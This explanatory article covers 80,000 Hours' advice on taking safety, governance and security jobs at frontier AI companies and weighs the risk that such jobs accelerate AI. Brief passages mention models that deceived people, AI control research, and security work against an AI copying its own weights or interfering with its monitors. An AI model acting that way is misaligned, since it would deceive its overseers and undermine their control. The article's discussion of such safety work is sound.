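# 80,000 Hours' advice on working at frontier AI companies

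## What is 80,000 Hours, and how does it influence who works at AI companies?

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. It is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. Since 2025 it has concentrated on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and some of its advice is about working at the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It tells some readers that a safety, security or governance job at one of these companies may be their best option, and it warns them against most other jobs there. Its staff also run a job board that lists selected openings at these companies alongside openings elsewhere.

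### Origins, size and money

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in Oxford in 2011. It was first called High Impact Careers, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* entry. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as they can, and then try to act on the answer. In its early years, 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. From about 2015, it shifted its emphasis to direct work in research, advocacy and policy.

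80,000 Hours' older advice became an embarrassment when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the organization's prominent examples of earning to give. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) said it regretted having held him up as a positive example. The next edition of its career guide put more emphasis on avoiding harm and presented him as a cautionary tale.

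Until April 2025 the organisation was a project of Effective Ventures, a group that housed several effective altruist projects. It is now independent. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that in 2024 it had about 37 full-time-equivalent staff, up from 15 in 2020, and costs of $10.4 million. By early 2026 it had 50 staff.

Most of 80,000 Hours' money comes from philanthropists. According to its page *Our donors*, it had received about £45 million by January 2026, more than £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its share of the funding has been larger in recent years. When 80,000 Hours appealed to the public for donations around the end of 2024, Coefficient Giving had already covered 80% of the fundraising target.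 Coefficient Giving also has links to Anthropic. For example, Carlsmith (2025), a senior employee, announced his move there in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. 80,000 Hours says it has not accepted corporate donations in exchange for promotion.

### Why it concentrates on AI

In its strategy document, 80,000 Hours (2026) argues in five steps that AI is worth worrying about. First, AI systems able to do most economically valuable intellectual work will probably exist by 2040, and perhaps much sooner. 80,000 Hours chose a cautious date so that the document would not become outdated. Second, such systems could transform the world faster than governments can prepare. They could make it easier for a small group to stage a coup or design extremely powerful weapons, or they could pursue goals of their own and try to disempower humanity. Third, the worst outcomes include human extinction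 or a permanent loss of control over the future. Fourth, only a few thousand people work on the problem. Fifth, laws and norms around AI are still forming, so a person who starts now can help to shape them. Each step is open to dispute, especially the first two. The last two explain why a career advice organisation thinks it can help, since they imply that one more capable person makes an unusually large difference.

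80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but kept producing material on other topics, such as global health, nuclear war and animal welfare. In early 2025 it announced that it would focus its new work on AI. It said the main reason was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, might plausibly arrive by 2030. It kept its old articles online, almost stopped writing new ones on unrelated subjects, and became more selective about job listings in other fields. Its advisers already prioritized people interested in AI, so their work changed less.

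Some readers objected to the announcement. One commenter argued that 80,000 Hours should have launched the AI work under a separate name, because no small new project could replace a trusted advice service that covered many causes. Staff replied that they had considered a separate site and might still build one, but they had to decide what to do with their existing staff and website, and the website did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. More relevant here, the announcement briefly gives working at an AI company as an example of a role in which a person can do a lot of accidental harm. 80,000 Hours therefore knew that some AI jobs were dangerous in its own terms when it was preparing to send more people towards AI work.

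### The jobs in question

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models, and which companies qualify changes over time. The 2024 revision of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a more recent page for viewers of its video about OpenAI, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as examples.

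At such a company, a safety role is a job aimed at reducing catastrophic risk from AI. It may involve alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), protecting models from theft, or writing the rules for when the company may release them. For example, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was recruiting analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

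A capabilities role is a job whose main effect is to make AI models more powerful. For example, an engineer might scale up training so that the next model learns from more data with more computing power. 80,000 Hours is similarly cautious about jobs in business, product and marketing, because it thinks they help the company succeed and so speed up its work. It believes the vast majority of jobs at these companies have that effect.

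Jobs are harder to sort than the definitions suggest. In August 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a separate website that takes many of its listings from 80,000 Hours, listed a job at Anthropic under AI safety and policy. The job, with a salary of $350,000 to $850,000, was for a scientist to study recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Controlling that process requires measuring it, but an outsider can hardly tell from an advert whether the measurements would also help Anthropic develop AI faster.

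Career capital means the skills, knowledge, connections and credentials that let a person do more good later. 80,000 Hours also counts savings. Some people take a job at an AI company partly to build career capital, with a path in mind like that of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

### How it reaches job-seekers

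The website has the widest reach. It publishes guides to global problems and "career reviews", which each assess one career path, including working at frontier AI companies. Penguin Random House published a new edition of the organisation's career guide as a book in 2026. The intended readers are English-speaking students and professionals, mostly aged 18 to 45, and 80,000 Hours also considers the AI chatbots they consult part of its audience.

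Its podcast publishes long interviews about AI and other global problems, including 45 in 2024. De Santis, who coordinated a recruitment notice for 80,000 Hours in summer 2026, wrote that the team regularly hears from listeners at leading AI companies who find the podcast useful in their work. 80,000 Hours also started a video team in 2025, whose first long film, about a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had 5.1 million views by the time of that year's review.

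80,000 Hours also gives one-on-one advice to a much smaller group of people. Successful applicants get a free call with an adviser, who talks through their decision and may introduce them to people already in the field. In 2024 there was about one call for every seven applications. 80,000 Hours has since begun to approach promising people without waiting for them to apply, including people who work at frontier AI companies. On the page for its OpenAI video, it tells these employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon" and points to former OpenAI staff who used their expertise and influence elsewhere. So the organisation tries to influence who joins these companies, and what people do while they work there and when they leave.

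Of 80,000 Hours' services, the job board connects readers most directly with vacancies. Staff choose the openings, about 5,500 in 2024, and each listing links to the employer. The selection has shifted further towards AI since the 2025 decision, and 80,000 Hours narrowed it again in July 2026.

80,000 Hours' headhunting service finds candidates for employers. A hiring manager describes the person they want, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates, and a human headhunter refines the list. 80,000 Hours paused the service in 2021 and restarted it in 2023, partly because it now expected transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) sooner and wanted programmes that produce results quickly. In one quarter of 2026, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, more than in all of 2024.

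| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Podcast listening hours | 129,000 | 275,000 | 375,000 |
| Applications for advising | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Jobs listed on the board | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on listed jobs | 147,000 | 432,000 | 962,000 |

These figures come from the review by 80,000 Hours. Clicks on jobs grew more than sixfold in four years, while website visits roughly doubled. Around 240,000 of the clicks in 2024 went to roles in AI safety and policy, a category that includes jobs at nonprofits and other employers as well as AI companies. Website visits fell in 2025, which the organisation attributes mainly to a cut in marketing. A job advert from May 2026 gives a figure of 3.5 million visitors a year, but this can't be compared with the visit counts because one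 visitor can make several visits.

### How many hires does it cause?

80,000 Hours uses the term "placements" for people who took up an opportunity, such as a job, volunteer project or grant, that they found through one of its services. By mid-2025 it knew of 142 placements through its job board during 2024. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 added around 181 placements, which the organisation found by surveying 91 employers.

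These totals include all types of employers, so frontier AI companies account for only part of them. In an appeal to donors, 80,000 Hours said people had found roles at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic through its job board. It has also published stories of people whose plans it influenced, including Neel Nanda, who went on to lead a research team at Google DeepMind, and Ethan Perez, who became a safety researcher at Anthropic.

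The placement count is certainly too low, because many people never report back and 80,000 Hours hears about the rest late. It thinks the true figure could be up to three times as high. The board drew nearly 6,800 clicks in 2024 for every placement then known, and tripling the placements would still leave more than 2,000 clicks for each. Click totals are therefore much better evidence of how many people look at these jobs than of who gets them.

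The employers' answers are better evidence. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable replies, about 20.8% of the top candidates came from the job board, which is a lot for one website. But only half the organisations surveyed gave usable replies, and a strong candidate who came through the board might well have found the vacancy anyway. That second concern matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are famous and attract many applicants without help, whereas most applicants may not know about a small research group until someone lists its vacancy.

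Headhunting provides better evidence of influence, because 80,000 Hours checks whether the employer was otherwise considering the person and whether the person had applied by another route. In 2025 it reported 15 hires in which neither was true. From 2023 to mid-2025 the team ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches. De Santis gives a later total of more than 40 people since the start of 2025. Most of the searches in 2024 were for organisations that focus on AI safety, so perhaps few of these people went to a frontier AI company.

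80,000 Hours relies on what people say about themselves to measure its influence over whole careers. By the end of 2022 it had recorded 604 "plan changes", major career decisions that people said they might not have made without 80,000 Hours, and it guessed that the real number was closer to 2,000. It has tried to exclude people who would have acted anyway. For example, its 2016 assessment left out anyone who said they would soon have signed a pledge to give to charity without its help. That rule is sensible, but it depends on people guessing correctly what they would have done otherwise. The sample can also be biased. For one user survey, 80,000 Hours sent personal messages to people its programmes had already affected, who are the most likely to credit it.

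80,000 Hours is highly regarded among effective altruists. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 59% of respondents said it was important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. Many people who take safety roles come from that movement, and years before a vacancy appeared, 80,000 Hours may have convinced them which problem to work on. A count of placements misses this influence, as well as people who read the career review and turned down an offer from a frontier AI company.

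## Why does 80,000 Hours say some people should work at these companies?

In its career review, 80,000 Hours says "it's complicated" whether people should work at frontier AI companies, because some jobs there may do a lot of good and others might be extremely harmful. Readers therefore have to judge the job, the company and themselves, and be willing to leave if they come to think the work is harmful. 80,000 Hours drew on three surveys of people it regards as experts. It last rewrote the review substantially in August 2024, so many of the company examples are old, but most of the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

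### Judging the job separately from the company

The case for taking these jobs starts with the claim that a person can reduce risk while working for a company that increases it. This is possible because applicants don't decide whether the company exists. Suppose OpenAI will train its next model whether or not a particular engineer joins. If she joins and makes the model harder to steal, the same model exists but is better protected. She should compare what would happen if she took the job with what would happen if she didn't, and the company's overall record settles only part of that comparison.

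The claim doesn't justify every job with "safety" in its title, because safety work can also make a model more useful and so attract customers and investment. 80,000 Hours accepts this, but thinks the roles it recommends often reduce risk more than they increase it. It offers no measurements to support that judgement.

80,000 Hours organizes its website the same way. In September 2026, the menu on its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* page listed nine AI-focused career paths, such as security, technical research and advocacy. All nine were fields of work, and none was "working at a frontier AI company".

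### The four kinds of work

80,000 Hours highlights technical safety research, governance, company risk policy and information security.

Technical researchers are trying to find a way to align AI that will keep working as AI becomes more powerful. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* adds that a safe system must remain useful enough to compete with less safe ones. Some researchers look for ways to train a model on human feedback even when people can't easily check its work. Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally to explain its behaviour, which might reveal a hidden goal before the model is released. Others produce dangerous behaviour, such as deception, so that they can study it. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be unsafe and design restrictions to stop it from doing damage. People in the field disagree strongly about which of these approaches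 will work, and some think that other people's approaches increase the danger, so an applicant has to form a view of the particular project.

Governance staff research which rules should bind AI developers, such as which tests a model should pass before release, and argue for their answers to governments. They can reduce risk by giving lawmakers technical knowledge that few outsiders have. As an example, 80,000 Hours cites President Biden's 2023 US executive order on safe AI, which it believes AI companies helped bring about. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the example is weaker than it was. 80,000 Hours also admits that these employees have a conflict of interest, since they help their company shape the rules for itself and its competitors. Its *AI policy and strategy research* lists think tanks, nonprofits and government bodies ahead of AI companies, and asks readers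 to study the career review before they apply to an AI company.

Other employees write and carry out the company's own risk policies. A responsible scaling policy, for example, commits a company to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add protections before it goes further. The aim is to decide what counts as too dangerous before a finished product is waiting for release. 80,000 Hours thinks the policy Anthropic adopted in 2023 influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create their own. But a company can change its own policy, so the benefit depends on whether its leaders keep to it when that is expensive.

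Information security depends much less on the leaders' intentions. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and RAND, an American research organisation, says they encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review *AI security* gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back in April 2026. Anthropic said Mythos had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and gave a few partners early access to fix them. Someone who stole the weights could have started attacking before the partners had finished fixing them.

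Security staff also protect training data from tampering and build barriers against the AI itself, which might copy its own weights or interfere with the systems that monitor it. Their methods could help governments agree to slow down, because countries are unlikely to keep to a treaty on AI if they can't check what the others are running. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, argues in 80,000 Hours' podcast compilation *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* that every good future relies on strong information security. The case for security work is the clearest of the four, although such work also helps a company commercially by protecting its trade secrets.

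According to 80,000 Hours, all these roles can be very hard to fill, because they require a lot of skill, sometimes many years of experience, and a thorough understanding of the technology and the risks. A good candidate can therefore make a large difference, because the company might otherwise leave the post empty or hire someone much weaker.

### What insiders have

Many people do safety research at universities and nonprofits. 80,000 Hours' reason for doing it inside a company is that employees can use stronger models, more computing power and better equipment for experiments. They also know things the company doesn't publish and may have stronger collaborators. People who write safety policies can talk to the colleagues who will have to follow them.

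Access to the newest models matters because new behaviour can appear suddenly. Nathan Labenz made this argument in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview with Benjamin Todd from May 2026. Earlier models didn't seem to deceive people, but later ones sometimes did, although no company had set out to train them to. Researchers who have to wait for the public release would discover such a change later.

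Todd added that employees are well placed to put research into practice. An idea for making AI safer doesn't help much until someone works out how to build it into a product. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has found the same, according to Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin reports that Shah's team once struggled mainly to find the ideal approach, but now struggles to get obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation. Shah has an interest in recruiting people for that work, but the point is plausible, since outsiders can't change Google's systems themselves.

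Outsiders still produce important ideas. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped pioneer AI control, and Shah counts that work among the most useful external research so far. Access also matters more for some projects than for others. Labenz suggested that researchers understand so little about the inner workings of models that they can learn plenty from freely available ones, but that aligning an older model may be quite different from aligning the newest. Todd agreed that it depends on the project, and he wants anyone who joins to have a concrete strategy and to know why they couldn't carry it out elsewhere. This test is stricter than the one in the career review, and better, because almost any researcher would like more computing power.

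### The argument for helping a responsible company

80,000 Hours makes a separate argument about whole companies. It thinks a responsible company at the frontier could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. Such a company could:

- develop good safety practices that other companies copy
- use its most advanced models for safety and governance research, and share the results
- use powerful but safe AI for defence, for example to improve security or monitor risks
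- put great effort into testing for danger, and warn others credibly when it finds some
- coordinate with other developers, by sharing safety techniques or even merging with them, to keep dangerous systems from release
- lobby governments for measures that reduce risk.

A company needs some of the world's most capable models to do these things, or at least to do them well. It therefore has to keep building more powerful AI while giving safety enough priority to reduce risk overall. 80,000 Hours compares this to walking a tightrope. If a company can do this, anyone who helps it succeed, including people in sales or recruitment, is doing good.

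Unlike the security argument, this one requires trust in the company. If the company turns out to be reckless, a security engineer there will still have kept dangerous models away from thieves, but a fundraiser will have helped fund its recklessness. 80,000 Hours similarly guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, but that the benefit of communications work depends on how responsible it is.

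Karnofsky thinks Anthropic is managing to race to win while still prioritising safety, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Karnofsky has a conflict of interest, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses the marriage in a note to the review because the review sends readers to an article by Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk.

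80,000 Hours tells applicants to investigate for themselves. At a minimum, it prefers companies that acknowledge the risks and employ teams to address them. By that standard it approved of OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind, but not Meta. The standard is easy to meet, since acknowledging a risk takes little effort. 80,000 Hours advises people to look for actions that take more commitment, such as large spending or corporate deals that fit the stated mission. It notes that OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team and reportedly didn't provide it. Employees are a poor guide too, because companies tend to attract and keep people who believe in them. Todd advises treating company leaders as political actors with mixed motives and checking whether they kept their commitments when doing so was hard.

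Even well-meaning leaders face commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, and 80,000 Hours expects this to make the companies behave more alike. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. If he is right, this weakens the argument for helping a responsible company but not the argument for security work.

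### Career capital and its costs

A job at a frontier AI company also builds career capital. Employees learn how the most advanced AI works and where it is heading. They meet people who will influence its development, and they gain an impressive credential. 80,000 Hours thinks this is among the best career capital for AI safety that many people can get. For junior staff, it may matter more than the good they do in the job, since they have less influence and more years ahead to use what they learn.

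That argument weakens if transformative AI arrives soon. Todd now gives career capital a bit less weight for this reason, but he thinks everyone should still plan at least five or ten years ahead. His example is someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive and makes up for the lost time in four or five years. A person with only five years in total would fall slightly short, because a year of training followed by four years at 120% produces 4.8 years of ordinary work. They would need a 25% gain to break even. Todd does say that people can often gain more than 20%, and someone who does useful safety work while learning loses much less than a year.

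80,000 Hours is wary of people taking a harmful job to build career capital. It doesn't rule this out completely, but it advises them to try hard to learn the same things elsewhere.

The job can also change a person's judgement, because people come to think like their colleagues. Someone who joins believing the company is careless may gradually worry less without hearing a good argument for doing so. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against joining for this reason. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes a similar experience in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He writes that he used to believe what he needed to believe in order to keep doing research he loved. Employees who own company shares presumably face more temptation than Bengio, who was mainly an academic. His conclusion, stated in the letter's title, is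 much stronger than that of 80,000 Hours.

High pay also causes problems. Companies often reward people for staying, at least in the first few years, and some employees stay longer than they think they should. A government or an independent evaluator may later hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company it has to examine. Companies may also try to restrict what former staff do or say. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company.

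### Who should go, and how to stay ready to leave

80,000 Hours thinks the people best suited to these companies understand AI risk very well, keep asking whether their own work is doing good, and can follow strict security rules. They could afford to leave, and could bring themselves to do it. They are less swayed by money and social pressure than most people, but they change their minds when they hear a good argument. Those who hope to do good by persuading colleagues also need social skills.

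They also have to be good at the work. For research engineers, 80,000 Hours cites a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which said it would probably interview someone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Applicants can try this themselves, but independence of mind is much harder to test, and people who want the job have a motive to rate their own highly. Todd notes that it is convenient to conclude that the most useful job is also a well-paid one at a famous company. He suggests that people keep close friends who will object when they disagree, and write down in advance what would give them reason to act. For example, a safety researcher might promise a friend that she will resign if the company moves her to product work and refuses to move her back, since she could otherwise easily lower her standards over time.

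80,000 Hours' main advice to people who join is to stay in close contact with others who want to reduce AI risk. It says employees should have friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success, and that researchers may be able to spend some of their working time with an outside safety group. It also advises employees to keep enough money outside the company to be able to quit, and to watch for changes to their job, even before they start. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles apply for other roles instead.

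An employee who sees something harmful can object. 80,000 Hours recommends saving objections for the most important issues and doing the job well, because criticism from a strong performer carries more weight. It expects many complaints to make no difference, but some do. On the page for its OpenAI video, 80,000 Hours credits current OpenAI employees with winning clarifications and commitments about the company's political activities. Even so, it thinks a wish to change a company from within probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

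Todd doubts that many people can do good at a company they consider harmful. He observes that people who disagree with their employer's mission tend to quit within a couple of years, and he thinks most people couldn't join a reckless company and improve it. He would still like every leading company to have some safety-minded people, if they can stand working there. So the work may well reduce risk, but only if someone can keep doing it without giving up or adopting the company's view.

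### Where else to work

80,000 Hours lists many alternatives that have fewer of these drawbacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute employ both technical and governance staff. They find it harder to recruit because they can't match company salaries, so a good applicant may make more difference there. Think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI study policy. METR and Apollo Research develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, and Benton left Anthropic to join METR. Redwood Research and several university groups do technical safety research. Most openings for people who prefer theory are at universities and nonprofits. Someone who mainly wants to learn machine learning could join a company that builds AI products, for example in medicine, but doesn't advance the most powerful models.

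80,000 Hours doesn't claim that outside work is always as effective as work at these companies. A researcher who needs to experiment on an unreleased model may have no alternative to a company job, while one who could use a freely available model has much less reason to accept the risks.

### Two invented applicants

A security engineer who has spent ten years defending a cloud computing company against foreign intelligence services would have a strong case for accepting a job protecting model weights at Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours recommends this kind of work, and she would be doing good even if she had doubts about Google's leaders. Few people in AI safety have her experience. She may know little about AI, but 80,000 Hours thinks most people can pick up the necessary AI knowledge much more easily than they can learn security.

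Many jobs in AI security are ordinary security work with AI tools, so she should still ask whether she would be protecting the weights. She should also find out what a government institute or a nonprofit would offer. According to 80,000 Hours, even nonprofits can pay as much as other security employers, though frontier AI companies pay a lot. If she takes the job, she shouldn't buy a house she could afford only on a frontier company's salary, because that would make it very hard to quit.

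Now imagine a marketing manager who is just as worried about AI. Anthropic offers him a job promoting its models to businesses. If he does it well, Anthropic will gain customers and investment, and have more to spend on training the next model. 80,000 Hours therefore advises him to refuse unless he trusts the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

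He might reply that he would donate half his salary and speak up for safety in meetings. 80,000 Hours allows that both could do some good, but neither changes the main effect of the job. His decision therefore depends on how much he trusts Anthropic. He would have to judge the company by its record, because his interviewers will speak well of it. If he has doubts, he could offer his skills to a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, or look for an operations job coordinating a safety team with the rest of a company. 80,000 Hours guesses that such jobs are often helpful, even though they involve no safety research.

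## Could taking such a job make things worse?

80,000 Hours would advise the marketing manager against the job because his work would help transformative AI arrive sooner. It calls this acceleration, and gives it as the main reason to avoid working at a frontier AI company.

The leading companies all want to build very powerful general AI, and nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Researchers need time to find out, and governments need time to write and enforce rules. Anyone who makes one of these companies more successful therefore leaves less time for this work. The effect may spread, for example if a rival speeds up to keep up or copies a published idea. It may also be smaller than it looks, because the companies compete for the same staff, chips and investors, so one company's gain can be another's loss. An employee might also help build the system that causes a catastrophe.

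80,000 Hours considers this argument very powerful. Its rule of thumb is "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI", at least until someone has worked out how to build such AI safely. A job can have two primary effects, so a researcher who makes models both much safer and much more useful would break the rule. 80,000 Hours calls the rule pretty reasonable but allows exceptions when the work probably reduces risk more than it increases it.

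### How the experts split

One of the three surveys behind the review asked whether people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI capabilities. 80,000 Hours picked the 22 people it considered best informed, knowing that they disagreed, and asked each to summarize their view. Eleven replied. 80,000 Hours published their answers in full, without names and with only minor edits, as *Anonymous advice*. It thinks the answers probably represent the range of opinion fairly well. Readers can't tell how common each opinion is, since 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask and half didn't answer. They also can't check which respondents worked at frontier AI companies.

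Roughly speaking, three respondents opposed capabilities work, three thought it was often justified, and five fell somewhere in between.

The opponents thought AI was advancing much faster than the methods for controlling it. One of them wrote that capabilities work mainly hastens the destruction of everything, and that anyone who must do it should do it in private. Another objected most angrily to openness, thought it unacceptable to publish advances, release code or make AI companies look like a good investment, and told readers who need a job in AI to find a company that doesn't push the frontier. The third pointed out that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both speeds up safety work and slows capabilities work.

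One respondent, by contrast, thought effective altruists worry too much about acceleration, because a single engineer usually makes little difference and can easily do enough good to make up for it. Another believed the danger depends mostly on whether the first few companies to build transformative AI can deal honestly with each other and stop smaller developers from doing something reckless. On this view, a capabilities researcher who builds trust between companies probably does more good than harm. The respondent made an exception for a researcher with an idea that would bring AI six months closer, who should probably keep it from their employer.

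The answers in between are more useful to an applicant because they distinguish one capabilities job from another. One respondent was most worried about work on the bottlenecks to artificial general intelligence, such as better model architectures or more efficient training. This respondent thought people should avoid such work unless it has a clear safety benefit or they take careful precautions, such as not publishing, but that most student projects don't matter enough to worry about. Another thought the skills junior engineers gain probably outweigh the harm they do, but warned against raising money or creating hype for a company, since those jobs are influential and teach little that a safety organisation could use. A third would accept a capabilities job to influence a company only if the job was very senior.

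### Safety research that sells

Some alignment research also speeds up AI progress. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second would rate highly. The trained model does more of what people want, but it is also a much better product.

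Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He says most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the harder problems that come next, such as how to judge work that people can't easily evaluate. Once a basic version existed, researchers could study how it failed and reuse its parts in more ambitious methods. On whether the work sped up AI development, he thinks other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well.

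Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He calls both figures wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Their views were closer than they first seemed, since Christiano estimated that the release of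 ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for a month or two.

Much of the disagreement was about whether OpenAI could have made an equally good product without RLHF. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially useless. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess.

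Even Habryka's estimate for one of the most commercially important ideas in alignment is a matter of months, and most safety researchers will never produce anything that sells as well. So 80,000 Hours is probably right that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance. An applicant should still be more suspicious of a safety project when customers would pay for the result. Christiano thought a better argument against people like him was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models in the first place.

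### Does work after initial training matter less?

80,000 Hours also says that some kinds of capabilities work accelerate progress less than others. It is most worried about scaling up pretraining, a model's initial training on a huge collection of text and other data. It is less worried about post-training, the work developers do on the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning and building applications. It reasons that scale, better data and better algorithms will contribute more than post-training to the next generation of models, although it accepts that post-training also improves performance and attracts investment.

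That was reasonable in August 2024, but reinforcement learning has since made it a poor guide. In one common form, a model tries to solve a maths problem or fix a piece of software, a program checks the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) credits this stage with many of the most important abilities of today's models, including extended reasoning and acting as agents. It can also take relatively little computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used only 3.75% as much on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero as on pretraining.

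The Chinese company Xiaomi reported larger experiments in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), where it calls reinforcement learning the central way to advance large models towards self-improvement. It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, whose score on a software engineering test rose from 58.4 to 72.6. It spent $0.9 million on the smaller model, whose score rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Xiaomi had already trained both models on many examples of agents at work, which gave reinforcement learning a good starting point. It also published its training framework and practice tasks, which will help other developers train models the same way.

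*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that pretraining sets the limit on what a model can do. Its evidence is a model that matched one of OpenAI's early reasoning models after further training on just 1,000 examples. So few examples could hardly have taught the model to reason, so it most likely already could. If so, reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has.

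In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact. They pretrained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to improve them at chess puzzles, varying how much computing power went to each stage. When total computing power was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. As the total grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for one model size. Models with more pretraining also improved faster under reinforcement learning, and the same pattern appeared in a language model trained on mathematics.

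On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. It did little for the larger models when they had 16 attempts at each puzzle, which suggests that it mainly made them more reliable. Reliability matters a lot in practice, because if an agent needs 16 attempts to fix a bug, someone has to pick out the correct one.

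These models were tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages may not hold for the largest ones. Still, the results suggest that each stage makes the other more valuable, and that developers with more computing power should spend a larger share of it on reinforcement learning. An engineer who designs reinforcement learning tasks at a frontier AI company is therefore doing capabilities work, like a colleague who scales up pretraining. 80,000 Hours' distinction still makes sense for someone who adapts a finished model for hospitals. The passage was still in the review in September 2026, and applicants shouldn't take it as reassurance about a job in "post-training".

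### Could delay be dangerous?

How quickly AI becomes dangerous matters as well as when. 80,000 Hours says that slowing down now might make later progress faster and more dangerous, because unused computing power could build up (a "hardware overhang"). If researchers made no progress for five years while chipmakers kept producing more and better chips, developers could use all the extra computing power at once when research resumed. AI might then go from harmless to dangerous very quickly. Steadier progress would give researchers longer to study models that resembled the dangerous ones but couldn't yet do much damage.

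The same could happen with money. One survey respondent described a "spending overhang", in which companies spend little on training today and so have more room to raise it suddenly later. Christiano would rather see transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have models that are close to being dangerous. He also thinks that if researchers had avoided RLHF to gain time, they would have lost most of that time later.

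The hardware argument works only if the supply of chips keeps growing when AI progress slows. But chipmakers expand partly because AI companies want more chips, so an engineer who makes AI more profitable may be adding to the overhang. OpenAI has argued that releasing AI early and often gives society time to adapt. 80,000 Hours replies that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also pursued huge projects to increase the supply of computing power, which undermines the argument in OpenAI's case.

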